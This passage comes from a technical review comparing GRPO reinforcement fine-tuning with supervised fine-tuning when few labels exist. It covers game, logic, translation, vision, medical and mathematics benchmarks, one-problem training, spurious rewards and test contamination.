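GRPO's clearest win came on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Both methods trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA for 1,000 steps, using 1,000 examples and a batch size of eight. GRPO improved accuracy by 62%, while SFT made the model worse.

The two methods trained the model to do different things, though. With the numbers 4, 6 and 25 and a target of 49, the SFT label would be just "25 + 4 × 6", because the labels came from a brute-force solver that wrote no reasoning. The SFT model must therefore find a combination that works before it writes "25 +". In a GRPO rollout, the model can try 25 + 6 + 4, find that this makes 35 and try something else. The test therefore compared reasoning with direct answering as much as it compared GRPO with SFT. Predibase did not try SFT with written reasoning, which gave Lin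 and colleagues good results on a similar card game. Addair and Garg concede that SFT may do better where very good reasoning data exist.

In a repeat of the test with fewer examples, GRPO beat the untrained model's reasoning by 18% with 10 examples and by 60% with 100, while SFT did poorly at every size. However, the untrained model had the same examples in its prompt, and its accuracy had begun to fall with 100, so part of the jump from 18% to 60% comes from a weaker baseline. Labels for Countdown, like those for General Points, are also never really scarce.

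The second dataset, LogiQA, consists of multiple-choice questions about logical deduction. With 10 examples, GRPO beat both SFT and the untrained model, and SFT did worse than the untrained model. With 100 or more examples, SFT beat GRPO. Asking the untrained model to reason changed its accuracy by only about 2% in either direction. Addair and Garg give this as the reason GRPO had little to improve.

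SFT overtook GRPO somewhere between 10 and 100 examples on LogiQA, but had not overtaken it by 1,000 on Countdown. This difference gives little support for a general threshold of 100 examples. The model's gain from reasoning predicted the winner better than the number of labels did. The post reports no repeated runs and calls the LogiQA differences relatively minor. If the smallest SFT runs also lasted 1,000 steps, they went over the same ten examples 800 times, and a shorter run might have avoided the damage.

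### Translation without translated sentences

*Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa, May 2026) gave SFT much better labels. The study trained NLLB-200, Meta's translation model for 200 languages, to translate from English into 13 others. SFT received about 997 English sentences with their human translations, while GRPO received only the English sentences. GRPO sampled 12 translations of each sentence and scored them by averaging the scores of two existing models: LaBSE, which compares the meaning of sentences across languages, and COMET-Kiwi, which estimates translation quality. Both methods used the same LoRA configuration.

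The next table gives chrF++ scores for the 600-million-parameter version on 1,012 test sentences. chrF++ scores a translation from 0 to 100 by the short character sequences it shares with a human reference. The languages are ordered from GRPO's best result relative to three epochs of SFT to its worst, where an epoch is one pass over the training data.

| Language | Untrained score | SFT, one epoch | SFT, three epochs | GRPO |
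|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 52.69 | +1.10 | +2.48 | +2.93 |
| Tibetan | 23.37 | +1.43 | +2.85 | +3.01 |
| Belarusian | 41.75 | +0.10 | +0.43 | +0.55 |
| Polish | 48.31 | +0.27 | +0.68 | +0.55 |
| Bengali | 49.84 | +1.07 | +2.15 | +1.99 |
| Czech | 55.13 | +0.17 | +1.08 | +0.57 |
| Yoruba | 24.28 | +1.28 | +1.56 | +0.97 |
| Chinese (traditional) | 16.60 | +3.74 | +5.67 | +5.07 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 24.59 | +2.29 | +2.88 | +2.28 |
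| Japanese | 29.31 | +0.96 | +1.46 | +0.86 |
| Swahili | 60.33 | +1.18 | +2.70 | +1.88 |
| Turkish | 56.49 | +0.68 | +1.80 | +0.95 |
| Arabic | 54.72 | +0.41 | +1.27 | +0.10 |

GRPO beat one epoch of SFT in nine languages, but three epochs of SFT beat GRPO in ten. The average gains were 1.1 points for one epoch of SFT, 2.1 for three and 1.7 for GRPO. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues describe GRPO and one epoch of SFT as comparable in computing time, although GRPO made three passes over the data and generated 12 translations per sentence on each pass. SFT also improved from one epoch to three in every language, so more training might have improved it further.

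Many of these differences are too small to matter to a reader. In a blind test with one annotator per language, the annotator preferred GRPO's traditional Chinese to the untrained model's by 68% to 8%. The annotators for Bengali, Turkish and Polish, where GRPO had gained less than two points, had no significant preference. The paper also gives a second set of scores for the same model, in which GRPO's gain in traditional Chinese is 3.94 points instead of 5.07. Its significance tests resample the test sentences, so they don't measure how much the scores would change if the model were trained again.

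Three epochs of SFT brought the Yoruba translations closer to the reference, as measured by chrF++, but lowered their score on COMET-22, a neural measure of quality, by 0.022. GRPO raised COMET-22 by 0.004. BERTScore moved in the same directions, falling by 0.001 with SFT and rising by 0.007 with GRPO. This is some evidence that SFT on a thousand sentences damaged the Yoruba translations, but COMET-22 is related to one of GRPO's two reward models, so the comparison probably favours GRPO. With the 1.3-billion-parameter model, GRPO also lowered the Yoruba COMET-22 score, by 0.006. The pattern was reversed in Tibetan, where GRPO led narrowly on chrF++ but SFT gained far more on both COMET-22 and BERTScore.

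GRPO needed no translations of its training sentences, but its verifier had already been trained on many translations. LaBSE was trained on large collections of translated text, and COMET-Kiwi was also trained on professional translators' ratings. Such a verifier is likely to be weakest for languages with the fewest translations. In a check on Tibetan, COMET-Kiwi could barely rank good translations above bad ones, so most of the useful signal came from LaBSE.

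The study also varied the number of sentences for Basque and traditional Chinese, and the results give no sign that fewer labels favour GRPO. Neither method produced a significant gain with 100 or 250 sentences. With 100 Basque sentences, SFT raised the score from 47.64 to 47.78 and GRPO raised it to 47.75. With 500, both methods made significant gains and scored almost the same. With 1,000, GRPO beat SFT by a significant 0.25 points in Basque but trailed it by 0.07 in Chinese.

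The stronger case for GRPO in translation is that it can train without any translations, on source sentences that are nearly free. In a further experiment, Garcia-Estrada and colleagues trained GRPO on 10,000 untranslated English news sentences and compared it, on news text, with SFT on the original 997 translated sentences. GRPO did better in Basque, Tibetan, Japanese and traditional Chinese, and SFT did better in the other nine languages.

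### A few images per class

The largest reported wins for GRPO come from models that read images as well as text. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Visual-RFT* (later published at ICCV, a leading computer vision conference), fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-2B to identify flower species, pet breeds, and aircraft and car models. For SFT, they trained the model on the correct names. For GRPO, they used the same names to check its answers, asked it to reason first, and rewarded both a correct name and the required format. The next table gives average accuracy over the four datasets. The model scored 56.0% before fine-tuning.

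| Labelled images per class | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.7% | 80.3% |
| 2 | 58.8% | 83.5% |
| 4 | 55.6% | 81.9% |
| 8 | 60.3% | 85.1% |
| 16 | 64.0% | 85.3% |

The cars account for much of the gap. With four images per class, SFT scored 40.5% on them and GRPO 95.3%, against 56.8% for the untrained model. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (Zhu, Su and Liu, 2026) found that the reasoning prompt lowered the untrained model's score, which was 82.6% when the model was asked to answer directly. Measured against that score, GRPO gained about 13 points instead of 38, and SFT on correct names cut accuracy by more than half. Even 16 images per class, over 3,000 in all, raised SFT's score only to 41.5%. A fault in the SFT setup or in how the test matched names seems a more likely cause of SFT's low score than a shortage of labels.

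GRPO also beat SFT on the other three datasets, by an average of 17 points with four images per class. Its lead was smallest on aircraft (74.8% to 67.9%), where SFT also improved the model a great deal.

Longer reasoning doesn't explain these wins. When Zhu and colleagues repeated GRPO on the same four-image datasets, the reasoning shrank during training until it was shorter than the untrained model's. Accuracy fell when they rewarded longer reasoning. *Taxonomy-Aware Representation Alignment for Hierarchical Visual Recognition with Large Multimodal Models* (2026) tells the model not to reason at all during reinforcement learning. Adding written reasoning, which the SFT examples on Countdown obviously lacked, didn't help SFT here either. When Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o write reasoning for the SFT examples, SFT did worse than it did on the bare names.

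Liu and colleagues also trained the model to draw boxes around objects, using four images for each of eight kinds of object and 200 steps for each method. SFT raised the 2-billion-parameter model's mean average precision, a standard detection score, from 19.6 to 25.2, and GRPO raised it to 40.6. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 43.0 before training, 44.1 after SFT and 54.3 after GRPO. In a harder test, the model had to find objects from indirect descriptions after 500 steps of training on 239 images. The overlap between predicted and correct boxes was 28.3% with SFT and 37.6% with GRPO for the smaller model, and 39.1% and 43.9% for the larger one.

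In these tasks GRPO's reward was close to the test measure. It included the area shared by the predicted and correct boxes, divided by the total area they cover. A 100-by-100 box placed 10 units too far to the right still scores 0.82. SFT treats the coordinates as text, so its loss isn't designed to penalise 900 more than 510 when the label is 500. The detection reward also trained the model to state high confidence in good boxes and low confidence in bad ones, which affects the detection score and can't be learned from hand-drawn boxes. GRPO's advantage here is useful to anyone who needs a detector, but it would exist with any number of labels.

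GRPO's lead depended little on the number of labels. In detection it was 14.1 points with one image per category and 15.5 with 16. In classification it fell only from 28.6 points to 21.3. Liu and colleagues also trained both methods on 6,000 annotations from 65 categories and tested them on 15 new ones, and GRPO still led by 17.7 points with the smaller model. If scarcity were the main reason for GRPO's success, SFT should have caught up more as labels were added. It did in one test, on drawings of anime monsters, where GRPO's lead shrank from 35.0 points to 12.1 as the images per category rose from 4 to 16.

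In *Visual-RFT++*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on new categories with a smaller training set of 10 images for each of 48 categories. The 2-billion-parameter model scored 16.7 with SFT and 27.9 with GRPO, and the 7-billion-parameter model scored 26.9 and 32.3. They also used GRPO to teach Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer questions about images by searching the web, with only 20 training examples. Its score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, rose from 53.5 to 63.8. The untrained model reached 55.7 when prompted to use the same search tool, so access to search explains little of the gain. But this task had no SFT run for comparison, and the 20 examples contained more than questions and answers. The researchers had written out the reasoning for each one, and the reward compared the model's search queries with reference queries as well as checking its answers.

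### Scans, banners and scanned documents

In medicine, where expert labels are expensive, GRPO beat SFT mainly on unfamiliar kinds of image. *MedVLM-R1* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2-VL-2B on 600 multiple-choice questions about MRI scans. SFT trained the model to give the letter of the correct answer. GRPO used the same letters as answer labels, with six rollouts per question and a prompt telling the model to reason. Each test set had 300 questions.

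| Test images | Untrained | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRI | 61.7% | 94.0% | 95.3% |
| CT | 50.7% | 54.3% | 70.3% |
| X-ray | 53.0% | 34.0% | 69.0% |

On MRI, GRPO and SFT differed by four questions out of 300. On X-rays, SFT scored well below the untrained model and not far above the 26% expected from random guessing. Pan and colleagues blame training on final answers alone, which lets a model learn shortcuts that work only for the training data. They did not test SFT with written reasoning, which they consider too expensive to collect at scale in medicine. The GRPO model's reasoning was sometimes empty or pointed to a different answer from the one it gave, so its higher accuracy on CT and X-ray doesn't show that it learned to read scans as a radiologist would.

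Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found a smaller lead for GRPO on familiar data in *On the Suitability of Reinforcement Fine-Tuning to Visual Tasks*. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B for 300 steps with each method on 331 photographs of banners, each labelled positive or negative. The untrained model classified 80.7% correctly, SFT 90.7% and GRPO 97.8%. The GRPO model scored 97.2% even when told to answer without reasoning, so what it had learned did not depend on reasoning at test time. On aircraft recognition, with about 6,000 training images, GRPO scored 83.3% to SFT's 75.8% when it could reason, but dropped to 63.6% when it had to answer directly.

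*Rule-Based Reinforcement Learning for Document Image Classification with Vision Language Models* (Jungo and Fischer, 2025) compares GRPO with SFT on Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, using 1,600 scanned documents in 16 classes. SFT scored higher on documents from the same archive, at 85.6% to 77.5%, though Jungo and Fischer suspect that unstable training lowered GRPO's score. GRPO scored higher on about 1,000 newer documents, at 96.2% to 94.2%, a difference of about 20 images. The newer documents were easier for both models, so they are only a mild test of generalisation.

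### What the wins share

The table below brings the comparisons together. Every score appears to come from a single training run.

| Study and task | Labels | SFT received | GRPO received | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addair and Garg, Countdown | 10 to 1,000 | Solver's equations, no reasoning | Problems and a program that checks equations | GRPO ahead at every size |
| Addair and Garg, LogiQA | 10 to 1,000 | Correct choices | Correct choices, used to score rollouts | GRPO ahead at 10, SFT from 100 |
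| Garcia-Estrada and colleagues, translation | 997 sentences | Human translations | English sentences and two trained quality models | Three epochs of SFT ahead in 10 of 13 languages |
| Liu and colleagues, naming objects (2B model) | 4 images per class | Correct names | Correct names, prompt to reason | SFT 55.6%, GRPO 81.9% |
| Liu and colleagues, detection (2B model) | 32 images | Correct boxes | Correct boxes, score for overlap and confidence | SFT 25.2, GRPO 40.6 |
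| Liu and colleagues, indirect descriptions (7B model) | 239 images | Correct boxes | Correct boxes, score for overlap | SFT 39.1%, GRPO 43.9% |
| Pan and colleagues, medical questions | 600 | Answer letters | Answer letters, prompt to reason | Near parity on MRI, GRPO ahead on CT and X-ray |
| Chen and colleagues, banners | 331 | Positive or negative | The same labels, prompt to reason | SFT 90.7%, GRPO 97.8% |
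| Jungo and Fischer, documents | 1,600 | Class names | Class names, prompt to reason | SFT ahead on familiar documents, GRPO on newer ones |

In all of GRPO's clear wins, the SFT label was just an equation, a letter, a name or the corners of a box. With labels this short, SFT learns from only a few tokens per example, while GRPO trains on whole responses and can reuse each label many times. Translation was the only task here whose labels were complete responses of the kind the model should produce, and SFT usually won on it when trained for three epochs. GRPO also started from models that could already do part of the task. The untrained models got 62% of the MRI questions and 81% of the banners right, so most groups of rollouts probably contained a success to learn from.

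SFT can beat reinforcement learning when the labels include written reasoning, at least for small models. *Reason-RFT* (2025) compared SFT on answers, SFT on written reasoning and reinforcement learning alone on a visual reasoning task. With a 2-billion-parameter model, SFT scored 39.2% on answers and 46.5% on written reasoning, while reinforcement learning scored 44.8%. With 7 billion parameters, the scores were 33.9%, 42.4% and 53.0% respectively, so the larger model did better by developing its own reasoning than by imitating written examples.

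Some of these results reflect SFT's failures as much as GRPO's successes. On Countdown, on LogiQA with ten examples, on cars and on X-rays, SFT ended below the untrained model. A team that checked a few held-out examples would have stopped training early or lowered the learning rate, at least where those examples resembled the test. Most of these studies instead gave both methods the same number of steps, which doesn't ensure that either is well tuned and gives GRPO far more computing time. Chaudhry did tune SFT, with 27 trial runs and three seeds per condition, and GRPO still won, but that SFT used the model's own correct rollouts. None of the comparisons in the table tests carefully tuned GRPO against equally well-tuned SFT on a few hundred expert-written solutions.

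## Why can training on a single problem raise test scores so much?

The most extreme small-data result for GRPO comes from training on a single problem. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one problem with its final answer, which raised its MATH500 score from 36.0% to 73.6% and its average over six mathematics benchmarks from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave 73.6% and 35.9%, so at face value the other 1,208 labels added almost nothing.

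### One problem and two million rollouts

Choosing the problem took far more than one label. Wang and colleagues first ran GRPO for 500 steps on all 1,209 problems and recorded the model's success rate $s_{i,e}$ on each problem $i$ in each pass $e$ through the data. They then ranked the problems by how much that rate varied over the $E$ passes:

$$v_i = \text{Var}(s_{i,1},\dots,s_{i,E})$$

A problem on which the model's success rate rises from 10% to 90% ranks above one on which it stays at 50%.

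The top-ranked problem is about the pressure of wind on a sail, given by $P = kAV^3$, where $A$ is the sail's area and $V$ is the wind speed. The model has to work out that $k = 1/256$ and then take the cube root of 2,048. Training on this problem raised the MATH500 score to 72.8% and the average score to 35.0%. Training on the problem ranked 13th, about a line that cuts a circle, produced the slightly higher headline scores.

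The base model could already solve both problems some of the time, and it solved the circle problem in 21.9% of 128 attempts. On the sail problem, it answered 12.7, which is correct to one decimal place, in 57.8% of attempts. But the label is 12.8, which the model answered only 6.3% of the time. Test scores doubled even though training on the sail problem rewarded the less accurate answer.

The selection method mattered less than it first seemed. Wang and colleagues trained on 14 different problems, one at a time, and 12 raised MATH500 scores by between 28 and 38 points. Training on the problem with the lowest variance of all 1,209 added 36 points. The remaining two problems almost never produced a reward, because one had a wrong label and the other was too difficult, but they still added 18 and 9 points.

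Training on one labelled problem still took a lot of computation. Each step sampled 1,024 rollouts, so the 2,000-step run on the circle problem scored about two million attempts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method saves no computation. They also saved a checkpoint every 20 steps and reported the one with the best average on the six benchmarks, which together contain 1,547 labelled problems. A team with only one label could not have chosen a checkpoint that way.

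### Improvement after the training problem is solved

Before step 100, the model was already solving either training problem almost every time, but its test scores kept rising. The average rose another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540 with the sail problem, and 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000 with the circle problem.

This is puzzling because a group of eight correct rollouts has no effect on the policy loss. Wang and colleagues' explanation, which is still a hypothesis, is that the entropy bonus keeps responses varied enough to cause occasional mistakes. At an accuracy of 99.5%, about 4% of groups, or five of the 128 in each step, would contain a mistake. A lone wrong rollout in a group gets an advantage of −2.65. They suggest that the bonus pushes the model to try new ways of reasoning, while training on the problem penalises any that lead to a wrong answer.

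After about 1,400 steps on the sail problem, the model began to mix the correct calculation with unrelated words and symbols in several languages. By step 1,860, much of its reasoning on that problem was gibberish, but its answers to test problems were still readable and it scored 74% on MATH500. Only a very weak KL penalty discouraged the gibberish, because the verifier checked only the final number and the entropy bonus rewarded unpredictable text.

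Training on the circle problem raised scores in algebra and number theory as well as geometry. It also raised the score on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, from 48.0% to 55.8%, whereas training on all 1,209 problems lowered it to 42.2%. These broad gains suggest that the model learned something general about how to answer questions.

### Much of the gain is in finishing the answer

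The base model often failed to produce an answer the verifier could parse. Only 60% of its MATH500 responses put a final answer in the required box, and about 40% ended in repetition. To measure how much this mattered, Wang and colleagues ran GRPO with a format reward, which gives 1 for any parseable final answer, right or wrong. The table compares the result with those of other methods that use little or no supervision. All start from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

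| What the model received | MATH500 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| A solved copy of the sail problem in the prompt, no training | 59.0% | 25.5% |
| Entropy bonus only, 20 steps | 63.4% | 25.0% |
| Format reward, sail problem | 65.4% | 29.2% |
| Format reward, 1,209 problems | 65.0% | 28.7% |
| Answer label, cube root of 2,048 only | 65.4% | 30.0% |
| Answer label, sail problem | 72.8% | 35.0% |
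| Answer label, circle problem | 73.6% | 35.7% |
| Answer labels, 1,209 problems | 73.6% | 35.9% |

Training on the best single problem raised the MATH500 score by 37.6 points. Rewarding format alone, without checking for a correct answer, raised it by 29.0, which is 8.6 points less. Averaged over six benchmarks, the single problem gained 18.1 points, 7.0 more than the format reward. The full set of 1,209 labelled problems beat the format reward by hardly more than the single problem did, so measuring gains from the model's score before training also exaggerates what a large dataset achieves.

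"Format correction" is a slightly misleading name for the larger part of the gain, because few of the base model's correct answers were outside the box. When a second language model judged whether each response contained the correct answer anywhere, the base model scored 35.8%, almost the same as with the ordinary verifier. The base model was probably failing to finish its solutions, and training taught it to reach an answer and stop. The improvement came quickly, with 97% of answers boxed and a MATH500 score of 69.8% by step 60.

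Prompting achieved much of the same gain on the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Putting the sail problem in the prompt, with a solution the model had written itself, raised the average from 22.4% to 37.4%, a gain of 15.0 points without any training. GRPO on the same problem raised it by 17.8 points, to 40.2%. The gain from prompting depended on the choice of example, since the four standard examples from Alibaba's evaluation code lowered the average to 21.7%.

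The gain beyond format seems to depend on practising a multi-step solution. When Wang and colleagues cut the sail problem down to its hardest step, the cube root, training on it gave an average score only 0.8 points above that from training on the full problem with the format reward. The full problem has almost the same answer label but gives the model more reasoning to vary and improve.

Changing the sail problem's label shows how much the correct answer contributes. These runs scored slightly higher because Wang and colleagues chose the best checkpoint for MATH500 alone. Training with the original label, 12.8, gave 74.8%, and the more accurate 12.7 gave 73.4%. A large number that the model would never guess gave 64.4%. Every rollout with that label earned zero, so the policy loss was inactive and the improvement came from the entropy bonus. The worst label was 4, a wrong answer that the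 base model sometimes produced. The model learned to give it, and MATH500 reached only 57.0%, still 21 points above the untrained score. A wrong label is therefore more harmful when the model can learn to produce it.

### The same problem on other models

Training on the sail problem most helped the starting models that were least prepared to answer mathematics questions in the required form. The next table gives averages over the same six benchmarks.

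| Model | Untrained | One problem | 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6% | 35.0% | 35.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4% | 40.2% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 35.6% | 37.1% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4% | 44.3% | 49.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5% | 19.0% | 19.8% |

Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, the publicly available version that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions, averaged 35.6% without any further training. The base version reached about the same average, at best, after GRPO on one problem. GRPO on one problem raised the Instruct version's average by only 1.5 points.

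Training on the sail problem also raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's average score by 1.5 points. Ten steps with the entropy bonus alone raised it by 2.0, so the answer label had no visible benefit. Llama's training was unstable, and almost every run deteriorated before step 200. The test was a little unfair to Llama because the sail problem was chosen using a ranking from a Qwen model, but even training on the full dataset raised Llama's average by only 2.3 points.

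Training on more problems helped some models. With 16 problems, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 21.0%, close to its result with 1,209, and the DeepSeek model reached 47.9%. The DeepSeek model had already learned long reasoning from a stronger model, so it had fewer simple formatting faults to fix. When trained on one problem, its performance began to fall after about 100 steps, but with four or 16 problems it kept improving for longer.

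### SFT on critiques of one problem

SFT can produce a similar gain from one problem with enough help from other models. In *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained models to assess solutions instead of writing them. Ten open models each wrote ten solutions to the sail problem. Seven teacher models, five from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, then critiqued each solution step by step. The researchers removed faulty critiques and trimmed the set to 600. Each training example used the problem and one candidate solution as the input and the critique as the target.

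For comparison, they ran ordinary SFT on 600 correct solutions to the same problem, written by the same seven teachers. The next table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks. The re-measured scores come from other researchers, who tested the untrained Qwen models more thoroughly.

| Model | Untrained | Untrained, re-measured | SFT on solutions | RL on one problem | SFT on critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
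| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 21.1 | 25.0 | 18.5 | 33.8 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.3 | 32.2 | 22.9 | 40.2 | 42.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | – | 15.4 | 19.0 | 21.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.1 | – | 24.6 | – | 36.0 |

Training on critiques raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score by 14.9 points over the untrained model, or by 10.0 points over the re-measured baseline. SFT on solutions made all four models worse. Both methods use the same kind of loss, so the difference in results depends on the text the model learns to write. The critiques covered correct and incorrect solutions from ten models, whereas the SFT run used 600 correct solutions to a problem the model could nearly solve already.

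The two-point lead over reinforcement learning means little. Wang, Nie and colleagues copied the reinforcement-learning scores from the earlier study, which had measured the untrained 7-billion-parameter model at 22.4, compared with 27.3 in their own study. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, they copied a PPO result, although GRPO had scored higher, at 35.0.

The difference in training time is much larger. Critique fine-tuning passed 75% on MATH-500 after about 5 GPU hours, while reinforcement learning needed more than 120 to reach a similar level. The 5 hours exclude the computing used by the ten models that wrote solutions and the seven that criticised them. The critiques averaged 614 tokens each, so the training targets alone came to about 368,000 tokens of text from strong teachers. The researchers also used 500 other labelled problems to choose the best checkpoint. Critique fine-tuning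 suits a team with access to a strong teacher model and little computing power, but it still needs a lot of teacher-written text about its single training problem.

### Rewards that contain no information

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on a large set of problems, replacing the correct reward with progressively worse ones, including a coin flip. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, and every reward raised that score substantially.

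| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 points |
| Correct answer, one training problem only | 26.0 points |
| A deliberately wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Coin flip | 21.4 points |
| Any boxed answer | 13.8 points |

Training on one correctly labelled problem raised the score by only 4.6 points more than training with rewards assigned by coin flip. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a later post by members of the same team, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points over its default prompt, nearly as much as training with coin-flip rewards did.

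Shao and colleagues repeated one-problem training on ten models. It consistently raised test scores for the Qwen models, but with few exceptions it did nothing for the others, which included Llama and OLMo2 (an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI). The lead researcher of the one-problem study was also on this team.

Qwen2.5-Math is unusual partly because it often writes Python code as part of its reasoning, although it can't run the code. The 7-billion-parameter model did this in 65% of its answers before training and in more than 90% afterwards, even with spurious rewards. Its answers were correct 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. If those two rates stayed fixed, a complete switch to code would raise the overall score by 11.5 points, about half the gain from the coin-flip reward. The rest of the gain must come from some other change or from better code.

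Random rewards can favour some habits over others because of clipping, according to the 2026 revision of the paper. The advantages are unrelated to the responses, so without clipping the pushes for and against each token would cancel on average. Clipping leaves an average downward push on tokens whose probability is above the upper limit and an average upward push on those below the lower one. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that a token which is already very likely can never reach its upper limit, so only the upward push can affect it. Random rewards therefore tend to reinforce whatever the model was already very likely to write.

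Researchers still disagree about whether this bias is large enough to matter. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, describes work that found it too small to matter and reported gains from random rewards on non-Qwen models as well. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports training OLMo-2 with random rewards on prompts made of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the prompts also included a general instruction to solve a mathematics problem, so the instruction can matter even when there is no problem to solve.

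### Had the models already seen the tests?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues attribute Qwen's gains to its pre-training text, which they say contained the test problems. They showed each model the first 60% of a problem and checked whether it could complete the rest word for word.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
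| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, some of which nobody could solve from the visible part alone. Its completion rate fell to zero on the two benchmarks that appeared after its release. This is strong evidence that it had memorised many of the older problems.

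To test random rewards without this contamination, the researchers generated new arithmetic expressions with five or ten steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of them and held back 300. Rewards for accurate answers steadily improved the model, until it beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained version. Random rewards made training unstable and did not reliably improve the model. Chaudhry's coin-flip run, also on newly generated problems, made the model worse.

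Contamination can't explain all of the one-problem gain, though. The larger Qwen model could complete almost none of the Minerva Math problems, which come from university science courses. Yet training on the sail problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 8.1% to 29.8% on that benchmark, compared with 22.1% for the format reward. This 7.7-point advantage over the format reward is close to the 7.4-point advantage on MATH500. If the advantage came mainly from recalling test answers, it should have been much smaller on Minerva. The evidence is modest, because Minerva has only 272 problems and the argument assumes that the smaller Qwen model memorised no more than the larger one.

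### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, argue that the decisive factor is how well the model can already do the task, which they call model-task alignment. They measure it with pass@k. If a model makes $n$ attempts at a problem and $c$ are correct, the estimate for that problem is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts drawn from the $n$ are all wrong. With two correct attempts out of 16, pass@4 is $1 - 1001/1820 = 0.45$, although only one attempt in eight is correct.

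They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DAPO for 300 steps, on either mathematics or logic puzzles. For one-problem training, they used Wang and colleagues' variance method to choose the problem. Operation and Counterfactual are parts of KOR-Bench, a set of reasoning tasks designed to depend little on prior knowledge. SynLogic contains 35 kinds of generated puzzle.

| Model and test | Untrained | One selected problem | Full training set |
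|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 40.8 | 65.2 | 71.0 |
| Qwen, Operation | 27.2 | 69.2 | 82.4 |
| Qwen, Counterfactual | 17.2 | 38.4 | 79.6 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5 | 0.8 | 42.6 |
| Llama, MATH500 | 32.5 | 30.3 | 38.6 |
| Llama, Operation | 60.4 | 69.2 | 76.0 |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8 | 0.8 | 21.0 |

Wu, Wang and colleagues class Qwen as well matched to mathematics, and both models as well matched to the Operation and Counterfactual tasks. Training on one problem generally helped in these pairings and did little in others. Randomly chosen problems worked almost as well as selected ones. On MATH500, Qwen scored 58.7 after training on a random problem and 63.0 after training on a selected one.

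The same study weakens the case for contamination as the main cause. Neither model could complete the truncated Operation problems, yet random rewards raised Qwen's score on them by 26.4 points and Llama's by 8.8. A format reward accounted for 10.0 of Qwen's points and 8.4 of Llama's, so the random reward taught Llama little beyond the answer format, but 16.4 points of Qwen's gain remain unexplained. Memorising problems may be only one of several ways a task can become familiar to a model.

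Another, simpler explanation for the SynLogic failures is that the models never solved the selected logic puzzle in their initial attempts. This left GRPO with no successful rollout to reinforce, so the researchers tried two easier puzzles. Qwen initially solved the first in 5 of 16 attempts and the second in 1 of 16. Both models soon mastered each puzzle and improved on others of the same kind, but not on different kinds. This is encouraging for a team with one narrow task, provided the model sometimes succeeds before training.

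Qwen already gave the sail problem's labelled answer one time in sixteen, so the label carries only about four bits of information, too little to have taught it the algebra and geometry in which it improved. Qwen had gained that ability in pre-training, and GRPO used the one problem to make it more reliable. A few labels can be enough for this, and a well-chosen prompt may achieve much of the same gain.

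Tasks outside the model's existing ability need much more training data. Training on one puzzle left Qwen's SynLogic score near zero, while training on the full set raised it to 42.6. Good results for GRPO with little data on Qwen2.5 and MATH500 are therefore weak evidence that it will work on a company's own unfamiliar task. The evidence is more convincing if the gain is larger than a format reward achieves and also appears with another model family and on problems written after the model was trained.

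## Does the gain come from GRPO's objective or from the data it generates?

GRPO and SFT on written solutions train on different text and weight it differently, so either difference could explain a gap in their results. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which is SFT on the model's own correct rollouts, helps separate these two explanations. It uses the same prompts, answer labels and verifier as GRPO, and neither method needs demonstrations. If it worked as well as GRPO, a team with few labels could use ordinary SFT software and avoid reinforcement learning.

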